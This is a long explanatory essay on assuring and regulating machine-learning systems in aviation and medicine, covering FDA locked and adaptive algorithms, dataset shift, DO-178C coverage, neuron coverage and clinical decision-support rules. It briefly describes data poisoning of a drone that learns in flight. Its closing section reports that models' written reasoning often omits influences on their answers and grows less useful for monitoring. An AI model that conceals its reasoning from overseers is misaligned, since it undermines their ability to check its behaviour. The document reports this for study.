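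The classifier now gives that healthy engine a score of 0.5 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.1 and correctly passes it. But the engine with vibration 2 and power 1, which had a worn bearing, used to score 1.1 and now scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.3. After one false alarm, this aircraft can no longer catch the fault that the developers trained the classifier to find, though the other aircraft in the fleet still can. If the mechanics had overlooked a real fault in the first engine, the correction would have been even worse, because the classifier would have learned from a wrong answer.

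The FAA suggests that AI systems that keep learning in use may need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. It expects existing regulations to suffice for learned AI, which does not change in use. This distinction determines which assurance methods apply and which research comes first. The distinction is accurate, since some systems change in use and others do not, so these choices don't rest on a mistaken picture of machine learning. The roadmap shows that a regulator can take online learning seriously without attributing it to every system that contains a neural network.

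### Is it prudent to rule out online learning anyway?

Someone who accepts all this may still want a rule against online learning. If hardly any fielded system uses it, a ban would disrupt very little. If a supplier does add it one day, perhaps with little mention in the sales documents, the ban would prevent it from invalidating tests already done. On this view, it hardly matters whether the people who wrote the ban overestimated how often AI learns in service.

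The case against letting software learn in use is strongest for weapons, because the enemy controls part of what a weapon's sensors see and so would control part of what it learned from. The Department of Defense already requires tests against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data used to develop a model. To poison a frozen model, an attacker has to reach the developer's data before training, but a drone that learns in flight might be poisoned by oddly painted lorries parked along its route.

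This is a good argument for a ban, provided the ban allows exceptions. A complete ban would also rule out systems like the one NASA tried in the F-15, which might one day save a damaged aircraft. The US handbook's approach to self-modifying code would work here too: a default rule, with a recorded risk assessment for any departure from it. The FAA plans research on runtime assurance, in which a monitor restricts a system's output to preset limits and a simpler backup can take over. Such limits could make some online learning acceptable before anyone finds a way to test every set of weights.

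Prudence is a much weaker justification for the other two requirements. It cannot justify using 20 flights to look for changes in the weights when a checksum would show whether they had changed. It is a reason against the UN definition, since a cautious drafter would want a ban to cover dangerous weapons whether or not they learn.

A ban on "AI that learns" could easily cover retraining, and the airline that fitted new engine mounts would then have to keep a classifier it knew to be wrong. A better rule would require the weights in service to match a version that the developer has tested and released. NATO already requires an electronic fingerprint for each modified version of a program, and developers could do the same for weights. An inspector could then check an aircraft or a drone in a few minutes, and the airline could still install corrected weights as soon as someone had tested them.

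## Locked and adaptive algorithms in medical device rules

A checksum can confirm that a device still runs the weights its developer tested, but not that the device is still accurate for its current patients. US medical device policy has focused far more on changes in the software than on changes in the patients. Much of the policy on software changes has used two terms that the FDA defined in 2019, "locked" and "adaptive".

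### The 2019 definitions

The terms "locked" and "adaptive" come from the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper of April 2019. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. The FDA's examples were static lookup tables, decision trees and complex classifiers, which have little in common internally. An adaptive algorithm "changes its behavior using a defined learning process", so the same scan might produce one answer in March and another in April.

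The definition of an adaptive algorithm overlaps with the definition of a locked one. The FDA divided adaptation into two stages. First the algorithm "learns" how to change, for example from new cases in a training database, and then an "update" puts the new version into use. A company that collects scans for a year, trains new weights at its offices and sends them to hospitals goes through both stages, but between releases its product also meets the definition of locked.

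The FDA distinguished locked algorithms, which manufacturers may update manually, from adaptive ones, which typically change through a well-defined and possibly fully automated process. This classifies products by how much of the updating people do. The distinction between retraining and online learning is more useful to an assessor.

The FDA counted the "ability to learn from real-world use and experience" among the greatest benefits of machine learning in medical software, and it called learning and adaptation "inherent" to such products. Yet it also acknowledged that the products it had cleared or approved so far typically contained only locked algorithms. Learning in use is therefore not inherent to such products. The locked products had all learned during development, and developers could have built some of them to keep learning in use.

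Software that kept learning in use would have been hard to regulate. The FDA described products that might adjust to a hospital's patients or to a particular physician's preferences. Two copies of one device could then give different results for the same scan. The agency wrote that it had not designed its traditional approach for such products, and that it might need further powers from Congress to adopt a new one.

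### Change control plans

The FDA's proposed solution was the predetermined change control plan, which had two parts in its 2019 version. The "pre-specifications" described what the manufacturer wanted to change, which defined a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The "algorithm change protocol" described which data the manufacturer would use, how it would retrain and test the model, and how it would release the update. The manufacturer would only have to document a change inside the region, but would have to go back to the FDA for a change outside it. For example, the plan for a product that uses skin images to manage scar healing could not cover a change to diagnosing melanoma, where a mistake is far more dangerous.

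In January 2021 the FDA followed the discussion paper with an action plan. According to *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance*, a systematic review of how companies market AI devices, the agency set out to establish a change control plan "for software's learning over time". The FDA evidently still expected devices to learn in use.

Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the statute lets manufacturers include a plan in certain submissions for devices in general, including AI-enabled ones. Changes under an authorised plan need no new submission as long as the device remains safe and effective.

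The FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in 2023, a final version in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. A plan now has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out that the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as the plan describes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

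Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the original device. Each patient's data could appear in only one of the training, tuning and testing sets. The new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). The developers also had to check that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

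Fibresolve was a locked device before the update, and its developers tested the new weights before releasing them. At least in this case, the FDA's route for software that learns had come to be used for retraining.

### How many devices learn in use?

Nobody appears to have published a count of authorised devices that learn in use. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising medical AI after it reaches the market, counts more than 1,500 authorised devices with machine learning by June 2026 and describes marketed devices as "generally locked" after authorisation. The FDA used a similar word, "typically", seven years earlier. Both words suggest that devices which learn in use are rare, but neither rules them out.

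Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%.

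These counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right and covered the same products, the other 626 devices in the three-year total would have had only 15 plans between them. The two teams probably compiled their device lists differently or identified plans differently. On either count, at least five out of six devices have no plan.

A device can have a plan without learning in use, as Fibresolve shows. The share of devices with plans is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share that might learn in use. The limit is only rough because a manufacturer could in principle have won clearance, without a plan, for a device with a built-in learning procedure.

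Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers have not been identified. It may be partly because manufacturers can already make smaller software changes by documenting them in their own files, without asking the FDA. Low uptake is also mild evidence against the hopes of 2019. If learning from use were among the technology's greatest benefits, more manufacturers might have asked to use the route the FDA designed for it.

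The older picture still appears in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025), an article on principles for such plans, which contrasts AI with conventional software on the grounds that AI models "evolve as they are exposed to new data". But the weights of a locked device change only when a developer releases a new version, much as conventional software does.

### From the same output to the same performance

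"Locked" is a reassuring word, and the reassurance rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input.
2. So its behaviour is fixed.
3. So its performance is fixed.
4. So regulators can concentrate on changes to the algorithm.

The FDA never stated the argument in this form, but a policy of reviewing a locked device once and then waiting until somebody modifies it relies on something close to it. The first step is true by definition. The second is true of a simple classifier if "behaviour" means the rule that connects inputs to outputs. The third is false because performance depends on the patients as well as the rule.

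Suppose a device's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. A specialist clinic uses it on 1,000 people, 10% of whom have the disease, and a general screening programme uses it on another 1,000, of whom 2% have it.

| | Specialist clinic (10%) | Screening programme (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 980 |
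| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90 of 180, or 50% | 18 of 116, or about 15.5% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

The general formula for the share of positive results that are right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. Only prevalence differs between the two columns. In the clinic, a positive result is as likely to be right as wrong. In the screening programme about 85 in every 100 are wrong, and if doctors follow up each one with a biopsy, most of those biopsies are needless.

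The last row shows that the device's overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so a hospital that monitored only this figure would see no difference. A hospital that counted alarms would see them fall from 180 to 116 and might mistake this for an improvement.

Whether the device has become worse depends on what doctors use it for. In the clinic, 10 of the 820 people it clears have the disease (about 1.2%), compared with 2 of 884 (about 0.2%) in the screening programme. Doctors can trust it more in the programme than in the clinic to rule the disease out, but much less when deciding on biopsies.

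The example keeps sensitivity and specificity constant, but a move to new patients often changes them too. A specialist clinic tends to see advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, for instance because the patients are older, while a given input still means the same thing. Concept drift is a change in that meaning, as happened at the airline whose new mounts made healthy engines vibrate. Both are kinds of dataset shift, and both can affect a model whose weights are fixed.

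Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science* eight months after the FDA's paper, that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms, and the FDA's approach to it, "miss the central risks of medical AI/ML". They traced those risks to concept drift, covariate shift and model instability (which usually means that small differences in the data can produce large differences in the output). They wanted regulators and others to monitor continuously how systems work in different and changing environments.

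The criticism is a little unfair to the FDA, which had also asked for monitoring. In its 2019 paper, the agency expected manufacturers to track real-world performance and noted that similar principles of data management and evaluation applied to locked and adaptive products. But the regular reports it wanted covered updates made under an approved plan, along with performance figures for the products concerned. A manufacturer that never intended to change its device would have had no plan to report under, even though, as Babic and colleagues rightly argued, such a device could still go wrong.

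The value of a positive blood test also depends on how common the disease is, and regulators generally leave doctors to allow for that. This is a fair defence of the FDA on the prevalence example, provided the doctors know the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence. The defence is weaker when sensitivity and specificity themselves drift for reasons that nobody treating the patient can see.

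### Evidence from hospitals

The best-known case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to predict it. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, in 7% of which the patient developed sepsis, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

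The Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.63 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Given one hospital stay with sepsis and one without, it would give the higher risk score to the stay with sepsis about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score was substantially worse than the developer's own figures. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

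Part of the gap came from different definitions of the onset of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined onset by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The study shows that a developer's performance figure may not carry over to another hospital and another definition of the disease. It does not show that the model decayed, because it compared different tests of the model, not successive years of its use. Whether the FDA regulates a tool of this kind depends on the agency's rules for decision-support software.

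According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan switched off the same model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. Dataset shift could explain the increase, but patients were also sicker. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so even a perfectly accurate model might have sent more alerts than the staff could handle.

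*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* provides cleaner evidence because the researchers kept the model the same and changed only the patients. They took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. They calculated that among 100 newly admitted patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more of the 11 and wrongly flag seven more of the other 89 than it would among patients from its own period.

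Sensitivity therefore fell by about 9 percentage points and specificity by about 8, although the weights had not changed. This moderate decline happened over most of a decade and would be easy to overlook on a ward. It is also a reason to doubt the comparison with blood tests, because a doctor who allowed for prevalence but used the old sensitivity and specificity would still have been misled.

It is hard to predict which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* describes a monitoring system run on data from several hospitals. Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, but the system found no shift in the data. It did find shifts at another hospital, when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. Models also transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals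 but not the other way. If a regulator had asked manufacturers to list risky events, they would probably have included the new troponin test and might well have left out changes in how often doctors order a test.

### Device law as a rival explanation

The 2019 paper plainly makes the mistake of treating learning in use as inherent to medical AI. It is less clear that this mistake shaped the rules, because US device law already focused on modifications. A long-standing regulation requires manufacturers to make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. The Congressional Research Service describes the whole scheme as one in which the regulator judges a device "at a point in time" and expects it to stay largely unchanged afterwards. This approach suits devices such as artificial hips. An agency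 that applied it to AI would ask first about changes to the product, whatever it believed about machine learning.

The case for change control plans also does not depend on devices learning in use. A company that retrains a locked model every year has just as much reason to want changes approved in advance as one whose device learns in use. The FDA had already accepted such plans for several genetic sequencing tests before it wrote the 2019 paper, and Congress did not limit the statute to AI.

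There is better and unusually direct evidence that the picture influenced the FDA's priorities. The agency itself wrote that the question of when continuously learning software needs a new submission had "prompted" it to "reimagine" its approach to review. The problem was real, but by the agency's own account, hardly any product it had cleared raised it. The picture probably helps explain why the FDA began with software that changes itself, and the law explains why it produced a system for approving modifications.

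The slow start on monitoring is harder to attribute to the mistaken belief that a locked algorithm has fixed performance. That belief would make monitoring seem largely unnecessary, but an agency whose strongest powers apply before a product is sold might neglect monitoring even without that belief. The second explanation is at least as good as the first, so it remains unproven that the word "locked" distorted this part of the rules.

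European law also regulates modifications. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt, much as in an American change control plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be, and that the EU's medical device rules have no direct equivalent of "substantial modification". In 2023, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans, under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable.

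This resemblance fits the explanation from existing law, because product regulators in several places have chosen the same approach. But it is not independent confirmation, because the British and American regulators wrote their principles together and later regulators could read the FDA's 2019 paper.

### Monitoring since 2025

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA took up the problem that Babic and colleagues had raised and asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It wrote that changes in clinical practice, patients or data inputs can make a device less accurate or reliable, and that most evaluation relied on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". These concerns apply to locked devices as much as to adaptive ones. The request proposed no new rule, but it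 shows that the agency no longer treated changes to the algorithm as the main thing to watch.

The existing reporting system is a poor substitute. Manufacturers must report certain harmful events to the FDA, but *AEGIS* notes that a gradual decline is not a reportable event. In the screening programme above, each of the 98 false alarms would look like an ordinary mistake. The decline shows only in the proportion of false alarms, which nobody has to report.

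Congress has asked the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance and patient safety once AI devices are in use. In January 2025, the agency published broader draft guidance on AI devices over their whole life, but it has not yet finalized it. Finishing that guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

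Generative AI will make it harder to use the terms "locked" and "adaptive" consistently. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said it was considering an approach partly inspired by how health systems assess and license human clinicians. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, the agency cited studies that call generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. "Adaptive" can hardly have the same meaning here as it did in 2019, because a chatbot can respond differently to every patient while its weights stay the same.

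ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical products, announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in the real world. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the project two weeks earlier but gave no timetable. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to measure performance over time, and has begun to receive reports of problems with AI through its existing network. Schabacker also doubted that requiring a clinician to look at each AI-assisted X-ray gives much protection, since a hospital that doesn't audit those checks cannot know how many serious errors they catch.

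Sensitivity is easier to check when many hospitals pool their results. In the screening programme, a single hospital would have to establish the true condition of all 1,000 people, including the 884 whom the device cleared, and it would find only 20 with the disease. Suppose the device caught 16 of them, or 80%, instead of the expected 18. A device whose sensitivity was still 90% would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time by chance, so the hospital could not tell whether sensitivity had changed. If the device caught 320 of 400 cases across 20 similar hospitals, the rate would still be 80%, but chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

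## A program made of written rules

Hospitals have to count cases to estimate a device's sensitivity because nobody can work it out by reading the device's program. An assessor can learn much more from reading conventional software. If a programmer wrote an instruction for every situation, the assessor can trace each instruction to its requirement, run a test that exercises it, and cite it as the reason for an output. Many assurance methods depend on this picture of software as a set of written rules, which is accurate for most software in aircraft and hospitals.

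This picture is also accurate for the ordinary code that runs a learned model. In the engine classifier, a programmer wrote the line that multiplies the vibration reading by the first weight. A requirement can specify that multiplication, and a test can show that the line does it correctly. The mistake is to treat evidence about the line as evidence about the weight. The line would work just as well with a weight of 8 or −8, but the weight's actual value, 0.8, determines which engines the mechanics open.

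### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011, and the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show compliance with their rules. The standard extends aviation's usual chain of requirements into the software. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At each step they record links in both directions, so that a reviewer can check that the code implements every requirement and that every piece of code serves a requirement.

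Engineers then derive the tests from the requirements, not from the code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercise, and the standard requires more coverage at higher assurance levels. A hand-written version of the engine software might flag an engine if vibration is above 3 and power is below 2, or if there is metal in the oil.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Fewest tests for the engine rule |
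|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major | Every statement | 1 |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement, and both outcomes of every decision | 2 |
| A | Catastrophic | All of that, and the independent effect of each condition | 4 |

The Level A measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false check, such as "vibration is above 3", and a decision combines conditions into one outcome. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. The engine rule has three conditions and so eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

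| Test | Vibration above 3 | Power below 2 | Metal in the oil | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Flag |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Pass |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Flag |

Suppose the programmer types "or" where the rule has "and", so that either strong vibration or low power is enough for a flag. A tester working to Level B might try one engine that meets the first two conditions and another that meets none. The faulty program gets both right. Test 2 exposes the error, because the faulty program flags an engine it should pass.

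Incomplete coverage is also useful. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the developers have to find out why, and the reason determines what they do next. They may have forgotten a test or left out a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose or belong to an option that this aircraft doesn't use.

Such methods assume, as the FAA puts it, that a designer can "explain every aspect of the system design". The standard's 1992 edition, DO-178B, was meant for hand-written software and already included MC/DC, so the assumption did not come from a mistaken belief about machine learning. Picturing a network as a program made of written rules would distort a certification only if someone applied DO-178C to the network's code and took the result as evidence about the network's behaviour.

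Weights might fit DO-178C's category of "parameter data item", a set of values that changes what a program does without changing its code. Developers must verify these values against requirements. An engineer can do this for a table of thrust limits, because a requirement gives each limit. But no requirement sets the first weight at 0.8, so developers could verify only that the installed weight is the one that training produced, which a checksum already shows.

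Aviation has nonetheless accepted some behaviour that engineers did not write out case by case. The FAA gives the example of collision avoidance. Engineers designed the algorithms in the older system, TCAS, around particular scenarios. The standards for its successor, ACAS X, replaced these with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. Regulators can therefore approve a system even when its individual values cannot be traced to requirements, but confidence in it has to come from other evidence, such as simulated encounters or what EASA calls learning assurance.

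### Two tests for one neuron

A neuron in a network typically computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero. With two inputs, its output is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and b is a third fitted number, known as the bias. This kind of neuron is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. As code it has one branch: if the sum is positive, return it, and otherwise return zero. With weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of −1, the neuron reproduces the engine classifier, because its output is positive exactly when the old score is above 1.

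An engine with vibration 3 and power 2 gives 2.4 − 1.0 − 1 = 0.4, so the neuron returns 0.4. An engine with vibration 2 and power 2 gives 1.6 − 1.0 − 1 = −0.4, so the neuron returns zero. These two tests exercise every statement and both outcomes of the only decision. Since that decision has a single condition, they also achieve full MC/DC.

Now suppose that training had gone badly and produced weights of 0.45 and 0, so that the neuron ignores power altogether.

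| Engine (vibration, power) | Weights 0.8 and −0.5 | Weights 0.45 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 (first test) | 0.4, flag | 0.35, flag |
| 2, 2 (second test) | 0, pass | 0, pass |
| 2, 1 (worn bearing) | 0.1, flag | 0, pass |
| 3, 5 (healthy, at full power) | 0, pass | 0.35, flag |

Both versions give the same answers on the two tests, which reach full coverage of each. However, the second version misses the worn bearing and raises a false alarm about a healthy engine. In hand-written code, an error can be in a branch that no test has reached, but here the tests reached every branch, and the error is in numbers that every test uses.

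Whole networks are also hard to cover usefully. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that full MC/DC is trivial for networks built from tanh and intractable for networks built from ReLUs. Tanh is a smooth function with no branches, so a single input covers everything. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so even 30 neurons allow more than a billion patterns, though some may be impossible to produce.

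Testing every possible input is practical only for very small models. If the engine readings have one decimal place, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations, which a computer could run in an instant. But there are about 10^1,888 possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey. Testers therefore have to choose which inputs to try, and many researchers hoped that some kind of coverage could guide the choice.

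### From lines of code to neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input exercised 100% of the code but fewer than 10% of the neurons. They concluded that code coverage was a poor measure for networks and proposed neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold ÷ all neurons in the network

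*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the variant of statement coverage for networks. Pei and colleagues themselves compared neurons to program statements, since each transforms the output of earlier ones. They also noted that the comparison is limited because networks learn their rules from data and have no explicit branches.

They gave a sensible reason to care about neurons that no test activates. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier responds to noses and another to red. Ordinary test photographs rarely show a red nose, so a network that mistakes a clown for a car could pass them all.

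The testing tool DeepXplore took several networks trained for the same task and altered an input step by step, looking for changes that would both make the networks disagree and activate unused neurons. When the networks disagreed, at least one was probably wrong, so nobody had to label the new input by hand. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons. One self-driving network correctly turned left in a street scene but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version of the same scene.

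These were real faults, but the search sought disagreement as well as coverage, so finding them does not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised this objection about coverage testing in general. It attributed earlier successes to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cited experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage, after which the measure could not help much in choosing more inputs. The paper reported that errors in unusual cases still remained to be found.

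In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They first showed how much coverage depends on the threshold. In a six-neuron example, the same input gave 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. They then modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the examples would also activate more neurons, and used the modified methods to produce 2,095 test suites, containing more than 200,000 images, for eight networks. If coverage measures the quality of a test suite, suites with higher coverage should be better in other ways too.

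| Property of the test suite | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Predictions spread evenly across classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The result on realism may matter most to an assessor. If raising coverage makes test images less natural, the faults they expose are less likely to occur in service. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they did not call it useless. They also noted that code coverage may not predict how many defects a test suite finds in conventional software.

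That is a partial defence of neuron coverage, since critics are applying a standard to it that code coverage may also fail. But DO-178C uses coverage to check tests that engineers have already derived from requirements, not to predict the number of defects. If the engineers find a gap, they look for a missing test or requirement. Engineers have no requirement to consult when a neuron stays inactive, because nobody specified what that neuron was for. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed four criteria modelled on MC/DC, a closer analogy, but neurons have no requirements under those criteria either.

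Neural Coverage, a newer measure introduced in 2023, drops the threshold that earlier ones used and calculates how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, showed that this value can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more inputs, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. Neural Coverage's designers dealt with this by ignoring any input that fails to raise the value, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest.

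Kim and colleagues also object that studies of coverage have mostly treated adversarial examples as the faults to find, and have neglected ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. The objection also applies to the 2020 result on defects, which used the success of adversarial attacks as its measure. Neuron coverage might be better at finding ordinary mistakes, but researchers would need to test that separately.

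*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) extended the question to language models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs containing random noise did, so the measures were responding mainly to novelty, whether or not the model got the input wrong. They reflected variety better, tracking how diverse the test inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly the inputs covered different categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more adversarial examples (4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction).

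Neuron coverage can therefore warn a tester that a test set is repetitive, but an assessor used to DO-178C may read "98% coverage" as evidence that the network is correct. The researchers who developed these measures understood neural networks well, so this is another case of habit rather than ignorance. So far the influence is much easier to see in research papers than in binding rules.

### What a doctor can review

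If software consists of written rules, someone can cite a rule as the reason for each output. US law sets a similar condition for some software that advises doctors. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

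The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers explain in plain language the general approach behind the software, the data it relies on and the results of clinical validation. The approach could be an expert panel, statistical modelling or "AI/ML techniques", for example. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's data for the professional.

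Two imaginary programs show how much this allows. Both recommend an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The first applies a published guideline and displays the line it used. A doctor can compare that line with the patient's notes and may find that the hospital stay was for a broken wrist and has no bearing on the infection. The second is a neural network, whose developer describes the 40,000 cases used for training and reports how often specialists agreed with its choices. The doctor can judge whether those patients resembled this one, but cannot discover why the network chose this drug.

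The "basis" that the doctor reviews is a reason in the first program and a track record in the second. The FDA's list of recommended information covers both. The picture of written rules does appear later, where the FDA says it will help professionals to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". Its first example is matching the patient's data to criteria in practice guidelines, a step that a network does not have. But the guidance is not binding, and it lets developers take other approaches if a professional can still review the basis independently.

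The criterion would also make sense if no medical software used machine learning. A doctor who follows a secret scoring table has no more chance to exercise judgement than one who follows a neural network, and Congress exempted only software that leaves the judgement to the professional. Software that fails the criterion remains a device rather than being banned, and the FDA can regulate it based on test results. The evidence that a mistaken picture of machine learning shaped this rule is therefore weak.

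The 2026 revision moved the criterion further from any theory of how software works. The FDA had previously excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which concerns recommendations. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency moved this limit to the fourth criterion without changing its overall approach, and still did not say which decisions count as time-critical. In the agency's examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events may escape enforcement, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight.

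The FDA's reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which gets worse when there is no time to consider anything else. A doctor with two minutes to act can check neither a ten-page guideline nor a neural network. The public record contains little else about the FDA's reasoning. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency issued the 6 January revision without seeking public comment, which they consider unusual for changes that were more than minor.

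### Do explanations match the computation?

Some tools offer a reason for a single output of a neural network. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and drew the maps again. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change drastically. Some methods passed this test, but others produced much the same picture as before, like a tool that traces the edges in an image without using the network at all. A radiologist who saw the outline of a tumour highlighted on such a map might wrongly conclude that the network had used the tumour.

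Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, but this text can leave out things that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and picking out cases where a hint had evidently changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1.

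This problem may get worse as models become more capable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning can still reveal a great deal, including plans a developer would want to stop, but an assessor who finds no problems in it cannot rule out problems in the computation.

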